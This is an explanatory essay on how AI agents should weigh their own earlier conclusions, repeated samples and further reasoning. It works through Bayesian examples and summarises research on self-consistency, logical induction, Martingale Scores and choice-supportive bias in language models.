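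The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one response, in which people treat themselves as measuring instruments and match their confidence to their expected reliability. An instrument that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question provides no evidence, so Aisha should return to the credence she had before the calculation. Her dials do support her conclusion, but she can only tell what they support by using the reasoning she now has cause to doubt. If a copilot with an oxygen mask repeated the calculation, she could rely on the dials again. An agent would be in a position similar to Aisha's if a developer told it that half its past diagnoses of this kind had been wrong.

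### Combining an earlier verdict with a fresh one

Suppose an agent knows that a fault is in either the cache or the network code, and considers the two equally likely. Its notes record an earlier verdict that the fault is in the cache, and such verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, whichever component is at fault. The agent now investigates again without consulting the notes, using a method that is right 70 percent of the time. The two verdicts are independent given the true location of the fault, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

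The notes alone justify a credence of 0.8 that the fault is in the cache. If the fresh investigation also blames the cache, there are two possibilities:

- Both verdicts are right: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Both verdicts are wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The agent's credence in the cache should rise to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. If the fresh investigation blames the network code instead, the possibilities are:

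- Only the earlier verdict is right: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Only the fresh verdict is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The agent's credence should then fall to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The earlier verdict is still more likely to be right, because it came from the more reliable source. If both sources were 80 percent reliable, a disagreement would leave the agent's credence at 0.5.

Now suppose that the notes are in the agent's context during the second look. Half the time the agent simply copies their verdict, whether it is right or wrong, and half the time it investigates properly. If the notes are right, the chance that the second verdict agrees with them is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. After agreement, the credence in the cache should therefore be

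0.8 × 0.85 / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65) = 0.68 / 0.81 = 0.84

After a disagreement, it should still be 0.63. The agent can disagree with the notes only when it hasn't copied them, so any disagreement comes from a real investigation.

| How often the second look copies the first | Chance of disagreement | Credence after agreement | Credence after disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 38% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
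| Half the time | 19% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Nine times in ten | 4% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Always | 0% | 0.80 | Never happens |

An agent learns little when it rereads its notes and agrees with them, because it may just be copying its earlier judgment. Copying makes disagreement rarer, but it doesn't make disagreement weaker as evidence. If the agent finds a mistake, it has as much reason to doubt the notes as if it had reached its new judgment without seeing them.

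This result depends on the agent copying right and wrong verdicts equally often. If it copied 60 percent of right ones and 40 percent of wrong ones, agreement would justify a credence of 0.86 and disagreement a credence of 0.53. Both outcomes would then be more informative, because the agent's choice to copy would itself be a sign that the notes were right. The calculation also assumes that the agent departs from its notes only because of what it found, not because, for example, a user complained.

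### Counting the same evidence twice

If an agent always copies its notes, its agreement with them leaves its credence at 0.80, where the notes alone had put it. Rereading a conclusion without doing any further work also leaves the credence unchanged. The note blaming the cache is four times as likely to exist if the cache is at fault, so on first reading it, the agent should move from even odds to 4 to 1. A second reading should leave the odds at 4 to 1, because once the agent has read the note, it is certain to find the same words there again, wherever the fault is. If it multiplied by four again, it would wrongly reach 16 to 1, or a credence of 0.94.

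In practice, an agent may not notice that it is counting the same evidence more than once. It may copy a verdict that the cache is at fault from its notes into a plan, and then into a reply to the user. Its context now includes three statements of that verdict, all from one investigation. Or it may conclude from test logs that the cache is probably at fault, and at the next turn cite both the logs and its own conclusion as grounds. If the conclusion came entirely from the logs and the agent still reads them the same way, citing the conclusion adds no evidence.

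An earlier conclusion can be informative when the evidence behind it is available but hard to interpret. Someone who multiplies the same two long numbers on two different days can use the first answer to check the second, because she could have slipped on either day. The first answer supports the second as long as she redoes the multiplication. If she only looks at the old answer and feels surer of it, she counts one calculation twice. Language models seem prone to this, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it gave that answer before.

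### What a model can know about its own reliability

The agent in the example knew that its notes were right 80 percent of the time. A person might estimate such a figure from experience, but a model starts a new conversation without memory of its track record, and notes rarely record how earlier conclusions turned out. A developer can measure the figure on problems with known answers and add it to the context. Otherwise, the model has to rely on whatever signs of confidence it can detect in itself.

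*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests this without relying on models' descriptions of themselves. The researchers first recorded whether each model could answer a set of questions. In the Delegate Game, the model could then answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, having seen how well the teammate did on similar questions. A model that can tell what it knows should pass to the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Of the 11 models, 8 did this better than chance would explain on hard multiple-choice science questions, but only 2 did so on short factual ones. The researchers also measured how closely each model's choices matched its knowledge, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The highest score was 0.32, and some of that could come from surface features such as the length of a question. The experiment used models such as GPT-4o and Claude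 Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best.

In a second experiment, the researchers told a model that it had previously answered a question wrongly, without showing it its earlier answer, and asked it to answer again. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to anticipate what it would have said. As a control, they told it that its response had been "lost in transmission". Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. But some may have done this by choosing more randomly, so the result is only weak evidence that a model can predict its own answers.

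The probability a model assigns to an answer can also mislead. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared Qwen3 models from 2025 with and without their reasoning mode. The 8-billion-parameter model tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct answers with reasoning off, but to its wrong answers with reasoning on. A developer who had learned to trust these probabilities with reasoning off would be misled after turning it on.

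Newer models still often give an answer when they don't know it. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for accuracy on the firm's test of factual knowledge. At maximum effort, the model guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. That is far better than the 92 percent the firm reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's 51 percent.

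Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, or about 24 percent of the total. It declines to answer the remaining 16 percent. If an agent using this model writes down every answer it gives, about 28 percent of the answers in its notes will be wrong. When the agent later reads the notes, it may not be able to tell which answers are wrong, because guesses can be worded as confidently as the rest.

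### When samples share the same errors

An agent could use self-consistency sampling to see how often its fresh answers agree, instead of estimating its reliability. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the method's large early gains to errors that differed between samples. But separate runs can also produce the same error.

Althoubi measured how often this happens by asking each model every question eight times. The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random from the attempts at one problem, are the same:

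C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is how many of them are the particular answer a. If six of the eight answers are wrong, four of them saying 17 and two saying 36, then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average results were:

| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
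| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (various subjects, ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If the model chose at random among the wrong options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. The actual rates are much higher, so the model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often on all five sets of questions, and the smaller Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers cut the error rate by about a quarter, with or without reasoning. On the other four sets, it cut the rate by about 16 percent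 with reasoning and 9 percent without.

The worst cases are when every sample gives the same wrong answer. Althoubi describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues that drew fifteen samples per question and tested an error detector that looks for differences in meaning between answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on errors that all the samples shared.

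Taking a majority vote across a model's runs can even lower accuracy. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested a Gemini model on questions about things that videos imply without showing. An ordinary single run scored 78.5, and the majority vote of three runs scored 77.4. On questions the model got wrong, at least two of the runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

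Shared errors affect the two-verdict calculation differently from copying. When the verdicts were independent and 80 and 70 percent reliable, both were wrong 6 percent of the time. If the same features of the code can mislead both investigations, both might be wrong 15 percent of the time, even with the same individual reliabilities. Then both are right 65 percent of the time, only the earlier one is right 15 percent of the time, and only the fresh one is right 5 percent of the time. If they agree, the credence in their shared verdict should be only 65/80, or about 0.81. If they disagree, the credence in the earlier verdict should be 15/20, or 0.75, up from 0.63 with independent verdicts. The earlier verdict is now rarely wrong when the fresh one is right, so disagreement from the less reliable fresh verdict is weaker evidence against it.

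For larger numbers of attempts, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes the attempts are worth:

effective votes = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If an agent's attempts have an average error correlation of 0.3, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes. More attempts can never raise the total above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. An agent that has reached the same conclusion in a hundred runs may therefore have little more reason to believe it than after ten.

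The same paper tried to make the errors less alike by using a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backward, but this did not solve the problem. Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper recommends better individual models or outside sources, such as the text of the law, instead of more votes. For the agent with the faulty program, consulting an outside source would mean switching off the cache and seeing whether the fault persists.

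## Should further reasoning move a judgment in a predictable direction?

An agent can change its mind about a bug without running a test or opening another file. It might keep reading the same code and notice that the function it blamed earlier never runs. Much of what a language model does between a question and its reply is like this. Conditionalization is a rule for responding to new evidence, so it doesn't specify how the model's credence should change in these cases.

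The reflection principle suggests that if an agent can tell that another hour of thought will leave it more confident, it should be more confident already. Whether this demand is reasonable depends on what we can expect of an agent that hasn't finished thinking.

### Thinking without new evidence

Standard Bayesian theory describes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, an agent must not be more confident of A than of B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, a perfect Bayesian must give it a probability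 of 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly say 0.1, but the theory doesn't allow that answer.

It also creates a problem for the theory's account of scientific evidence. On the standard account, which Eells sets out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence E supports a theory T when p(T|E) is greater than p(T). But if a scientist is already certain of E, the two are equal, so E cannot support any theory. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein worked out in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. This gave him good reason to be more confident of the theory, even though he had learned only what it implied and nothing new about Mercury.

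The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, a chess program's estimate of White's chances changes as the program searches more moves ahead, even though the position on the board already determines everything the search will find.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that people must respect a logical fact only once they know it. On this view, accepting a set of bets that is bound to lose shows that a person is irrational only if she could know that it will lose. Suppose someone charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, she is certain to lose 90 cents, but she hasn't done anything unreasonable. Hacking's proposal permits her to have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7. But it seems to permit 0.9 as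 well, because it places few limits on what to believe before one knows the answer, or on how that belief should change as one thinks.

### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution called logical induction. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a credence of 0.1 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents. Each day, a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices on statements the prover may not reach for years.

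The traders in this market are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares at 15 cents in claims that some distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader could sell it a share in every such claim and make an average of about 5 cents on each, since about one in ten would pay out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, because it protects the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power and lets them win a limited amount before the prices adjust.

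Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that passes the test. It simulates the traders, limits each one's budget, and combines them into one giant trader that would profit without limit if any of them could. It then searches for prices at which the giant trader's trades on day n can earn at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar, however the unproved statements turn out, so its total gain over all days never exceeds $1.

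Two of the results concern the reasoner's trust in its own later judgments. Roughly stated, they are

P_now(A) ≈ the expected value, now, of P_later(A)

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

Under the first formula, the reasoner expects no net change from further thinking. If prices in some easily described class of statements regularly rose over time, a trader could profit by buying early and selling late. Under the second, if the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95 percent confident of A, its current confidence in A on that supposition is at least about 95 percent. This resembles the reflection principle, but supposes a later confidence of "more than p" instead of an exact value.

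This self-trust has one sensible exception. Let A be the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5." If the later credence is 0.5 or more, A is false. A reasoner that supposes its later credence will be at least 0.5 should therefore give A a credence of 0 under that supposition, rather than defer to the later credence. The exact theorem allows for this by blurring the threshold p slightly.

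Both results hold only in the limit. The gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as the days go by, but the proofs give poor guarantees about how fast, and on any particular day the credences may be badly wrong. The algorithm is also far too slow to use and has no method for choosing what to think about next, so a debugging agent couldn't use it to plan the next ten minutes. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical." Still, it shows that an agent can avoid predictable changes of mind without being logically omniscient, because it can learn from experience which way its thinking tends to go.

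### The obstacle for a system that relies on proof

A system that accepts only what it can prove has more trouble trusting itself. It might want to adopt the principle "whatever I prove is true," so that it could rely on theorems it will prove tomorrow. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

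If the system proves "if I can prove A, then A," then it proves A.

If a system could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1," and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy in general. It can still check any particular proof line by line, but that doesn't help when it has to approve a future version of itself whose proofs it cannot foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. In the simplest designs, each version can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own.

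A logical inductor avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it doesn't rely on a proof that it is trustworthy. It comes to assign a probability near 1 to finding no contradiction in proofs of any length it can compute, but it never assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic being consistent. A language model's trust in its own reasoning could also only be a matter of degree, based on its record, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

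### The Martingale Score

A belief has the martingale property if its expected next change, given its present value, is zero. Writing b for the belief and Δb for the change, this means

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p from 0 to 1

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' beliefs behave this way when the models reason without outside evidence. It looked for belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency for a belief to move further in the direction it already leans, whatever the evidence.

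It is hard to detect entrenchment in a single case, because a model that grows more confident may simply have found a good argument. So they collected many questions and fitted a straight line to the results:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. If it is 0.1, the expected change in a belief that starts at 0.75 is 0.05 higher than in one that starts at 0.25. For example, the higher belief might rise by 0.025 while the lower one falls by 0.025. A positive score indicates entrenchment, and a negative score means that beliefs tend to move against their initial leaning.

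The questions came from three areas:

- forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events after the models' training data ended
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it
- papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, where the model had to decide on acceptance from the abstract and reviews

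He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Each reasoned either in a chain of thought or by debating a copy of itself. The three prompts used with each model contained no special instruction, an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, or an instruction to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief." There were 54 setups for each way of reasoning. GPT-4o acted as judge and assigned a probability to the answer after each step.

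| Questions | Chain of thought: positive scores | Chain of thought: average | Debate: positive scores | Debate: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The three negative scores all came from paper review under the prompt that told models to argue for their existing belief, where negative scores would be least expected. The average of 0.086 for paper review matches the scores only if those three are counted as positive. With their minus signs, the average is 0.057.

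These scores measure a single step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over several steps. If 0.5 is the neutral point and each step has a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.60 will reach about 0.66 after five steps.

Debate removed the pattern in forecasting, but not in paper review. The average score varied only slightly with the prompt. It was 0.082 when the prompt told models to stick to their belief, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.072 when it told them to be critical. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed clearly less entrenchment than the others.

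He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score. On yes-or-no questions they scored only the probability of "yes," so always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had penalties slightly below 0.25, and setups with a score around 0.04 had penalties above 0.25. The link between higher Martingale Scores and lower accuracy persisted when they controlled for the model, the prompt and the way of reasoning. They couldn't show this link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

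The comparison ignores the sign of the Martingale Score, so −0.09 and 0.09 count as equally bad. It therefore suggests that forecasts are worse when belief changes are predictable in either direction, which is not quite the same as entrenchment making them worse.

### What a positive slope can and cannot show

The martingale property in Bayesian theory concerns an agent's own expectations, whereas the regression pools the changes that actually occurred across many questions. A perfectly rational agent can therefore satisfy the property and still produce a nonzero slope. Suppose an agent is forecasting a hundred local elections and gives each favorite 0.7 and each underdog 0.3. It hasn't yet considered whether polls understate favorites, and thinks that doing so is equally likely to raise or lower its forecasts for them by 0.1. It then concludes that polls do understate favorites, and moves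 every favorite to 0.8 and every underdog to 0.2. The slope is 0.5, even though the agent's expected change was zero in every election. If it had reached the opposite conclusion, the slope would have been −0.5.

A coincidence like this can't easily explain positive scores across three unrelated sets of questions. A more likely innocent explanation is that the first answers were too cautious. Suppose further reasoning moves a model's quick answer from 0.6 to 0.8 on some questions and from 0.4 to 0.2 on others. This gives a Martingale Score of 2, which is very large. Whether the reasoning did any harm depends on how often the answers that started at 0.6 were right.

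| Share of answers that were right | Expected Brier score at 0.6 | Expected Brier score at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The Martingale Score is the same in both rows, although reasoning improved the model's forecasts in the top row and made it overconfident in the bottom row. The model in the top row still has a flaw. If it was possible to predict that its answers of 0.6 usually end up at 0.8, it should have answered 0.8 at the start. But that flaw is in the first answer, and making the model reason less would make its forecasts worse.

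He and colleagues found that reasoning tended slightly to bring beliefs closer to the truth overall, so some of the movement they measured was probably of the harmless kind. This ambiguity is most serious on r/ChangeMyView, where 35 of the 36 scores were positive and there is no record of right answers to check against. In forecasting, a developer could check past results. If answers that start at 0.6 turn out right 80 percent of the time, the agent can begin at 0.8. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, it should stay near 0.6, however convincing its later reasoning seems.

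A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either, because a model that never revises its beliefs has a Δb of zero on every question and therefore a perfect Martingale Score.

The measurement can push the slope in either direction. The judge was instructed to give its own assessment, as an independent observer, after reading each step. If a model settled on an answer at the start and spent ten steps defending it, the judge might be persuaded only gradually. The score would then reflect the judge's growing confidence, even though the model's confidence had not changed. Human evaluators' ratings correlated well with GPT-4o's (0.88 and 0.72, on about twenty problems each), but human readers can also be persuaded gradually.

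Random error pushes the slope down. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.6 throughout, but the judge misreads it as 0.7 at the first step and then reads it correctly. The belief seems to have started high and fallen. If the judge misreads it as 0.5, it seems to have started low and risen. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that an agent with no real tendency in either direction will get a slope of about

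−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.05, this comes to −0.038. That is about the size of the average forecasting score, with the opposite sign. With that much error, a measured slope of 0.037 would correspond to a true one of about 0.08.

Akke and colleagues confirmed the effect on a simulated agent that updated perfectly. It scored −0.035 when they added noise to its beliefs, and 0.002 after they corrected for the noise. So random misreading can't have produced the positive scores, and may have made them too low. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. A judge that reads a whole chain of thought at once may make the same mistake throughout, in which case its errors reduce the slope much less.

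*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that needs no judge. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view and no new information. They read the probability of each option directly from the model. Averaged over many such runs, the probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled, whereas they would have stayed level if the model's beliefs had the martingale property. The drift was much smaller when the researchers first put five fresh answers into the prompt. The model seems to estimate its uncertainty better from a sample of its own fresh answers than in its first probability.

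### Models trained to reason at length

He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which have since become standard. Akke and colleagues tested five such models in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models proposed batches of experiments in chemistry and protein design, received the results, and proposed more. A judge used each model's reasoning to estimate the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe.

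The corrected Martingale Scores were negative at every stage. The models overreacted to new results, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding because these models received new data at every step, whereas the earlier ones had only their own arguments. Neither experiment tests why this happens, but both patterns might come from models giving too much weight to whatever is in their context, whether that is laboratory results or their own arguments for their first opinion.

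Two other studies tracked how models' answers develop during long reasoning without new data. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) interrupted models from three families partway through their reasoning and measured how probable their eventual answer was at that point. The probability usually jumped at a single step and then hardly moved, even when the model went on to express doubts and recheck its work. Stopping after the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. Past that point, such a model would score close to zero for entrenchment, but only because it has stopped reconsidering. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), however, followed the probabilities of all the possible answers in 16 open-weight models and found that the route to an answer varied widely, even for one model on one kind of task.

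A model's final answer is often the one it would have given without reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models answered questions immediately and then, separately, with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the models often reached the same wrong answer after reasoning. In those cases, an agent that treats its reasoning as independent support for its first answer is counting the same mistake twice.

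*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how a model can become more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons. When gpt-oss-20b had to recall a date it didn't know, it began with "maybe in 2005" and, after more reasoning, wrote that it was fairly sure of that year. Models in the study sometimes made up details that supported their first guess as they reasoned.

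More reasoning can also correct errors. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy rose from 46 percent when it answered without thinking to 74 percent with heavy reasoning. The model was still far too confident, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 49 percentage points to about 25.

The benefit of longer reasoning may not extend to questions of judgment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on business decisions that each included a feature known to mislead people, and varied how long the models could think. Longer thinking did not reliably reduce the effect of these features. The only humanlike bias was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Asking models to restate the number before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, though five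 questions are too few to be sure. All seven models leaned in the opposite direction to confirmation bias, the human counterpart of entrenchment, but this effect was not reliable.

*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values distort their factual estimates, found less bias in longer reasoning for most of the models it tested. It warns against concluding that the extra reasoning reduced the bias, because part of the difference was there before the extra reasoning began. Short chains of thought tended to start far toward the side that the model's values favored, while long ones started nearer the middle.

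*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports examples of both outcomes that the Martingale Score cannot distinguish. It used reinforcement learning to train two forecasting agents, one with PPO and one with GRPO, and recorded their forecasts as they researched 229 questions. Both became more confident as they went on. The PPO agent's Brier score fell from 0.200 to 0.160, the same improvement as in the example of the overcautious first answer. The GRPO agent's average confidence rose from 69.8 to 74.9 percent, but its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183. The agents could look things up, so not all of the change came from reasoning. In both cases, a developer could have predicted that confidence would rise, but would have needed the outcomes to tell whether the forecasts had become more accurate.

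## What do models do when they can see their earlier answer?

Rereading its own answer gives a model no new information about the question, so its confidence should not change. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models that could see their earlier answer with the same models when the answer was hidden. The same comparison can't be made with people, because they remember their answers.

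### Two turns and an invented adviser

In the first turn, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b", rescaled to fit its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. In the second turn, the model saw the exchange again, along with advice from another language model, and gave a final answer. Three things varied in the second turn:

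- the model's first answer (visible, or hidden behind "xx")
- the advice (the same answer, the opposite answer, or "xx")
- the adviser's stated accuracy (from 50 percent, which is chance, up to 100 percent)

The researchers made up the adviser and wrote its advice to fit each condition. With six levels of accuracy, there were 36 conditions. They focused on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each condition.

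In the baseline condition, the first answer and the advice were both hidden, so the model had no new information. If it still changed its answer, this was because its output is partly random or because the wording of the prompt had changed slightly.

### A visible answer is harder to change

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. The researchers also used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The last two columns show how far its actual confidence was above or below that figure on average.

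| Advice | Answer changed (hidden) | Answer changed (visible) | Excess confidence (hidden) | Excess confidence (visible) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |

(The 12 percent is inferred from the overall average.)

The top row shows the effect of the visible answer alone. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for people's tendency to favor an option because they chose it, and Kumaran and colleagues apply the term to the model's extra confidence and its reluctance to change its answer. Gemma answered about 76 percent of such questions correctly. If its average confidence started at 0.76, a rise of 0.21 would take it to 0.97, although its answers were no better than before.

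Gemma's first answer was not an independent check on its second. The model picked a letter without reasoning first, according to the probabilities it had just computed. The letter adds no information about the city beyond those probabilities, so a model that becomes more confident after seeing it is counting the same evidence twice.

When Gemma received opposing advice, its confidence was closer to the correct figure if it could see its earlier answer, because two errors partly canceled out. Seeing the answer made the model too confident, and the advice then lowered its confidence too much.

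### Opposing advice counts for too much

When the answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice changed it by 1.1 times that amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice changed confidence by 2.0 times the prescribed amount, after the researchers subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer.

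Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.85 in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become

0.85 × 0.30 / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.255 / 0.360 = 0.71

This is a fall of 0.14. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave the model's confidence at about 0.48, so it would switch to the other answer. The multiplier is an average and can't apply in every case. If the adviser were 90 percent accurate, the correct confidence would be 0.39, and multiplying the fall by 2.58 would take the model's confidence below zero.

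On a question with two options, a model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma overreacted to advice when its earlier answer was hidden, switching far more readily than this rule allows.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
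| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser with 50 percent accuracy unless its own confidence was above 0.77, even though the prompt stated that 50 percent was chance.

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The prompt described the adviser as trained on the same dataset, so the two might share some mistakes. But when the adviser is less accurate than the model, shared mistakes make disagreement weaker evidence that the model is wrong, so the model should have moved even less.

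Other models showed similar effects:

| Model | Changed under opposing advice (hidden) | Changed under opposing advice (visible) | Effect of opposing advice compared with Bayes' rule (hidden) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

Seeing its earlier answer seems to have made little difference to GPT-4o only when the advice opposed that answer. With no advice, it changed 35.2 percent of hidden answers and 0.7 percent of visible ones. The researchers couldn't measure confidence in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, because OpenAI did not give access to its probabilities. They also tested a small DeepSeek model, which changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it (47.2 percent) than when it disagreed (33.7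 percent). They didn't analyze that model further because it evidently couldn't follow the advice.

### Copying, context and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for the first effect, that the model copies the visible answer without looking at the question again. They asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent for its own correct answers, so it wasn't merely copying. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of the advice it received supported the wrong answer, which may account for part of this.

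Another possible explanation is that models trust what is written in the context over what they remember from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The model changed 33.2 percent of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2 percent when they were visible. This gap of 16 points is slightly smaller than the original 19, so most of the bias remained, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the decrease is significant.

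The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 31.3 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2 percent when it was visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to be consistent with oneself. However, the bias may have disappeared partly because the new prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt did not describe the model's own accuracy that way.

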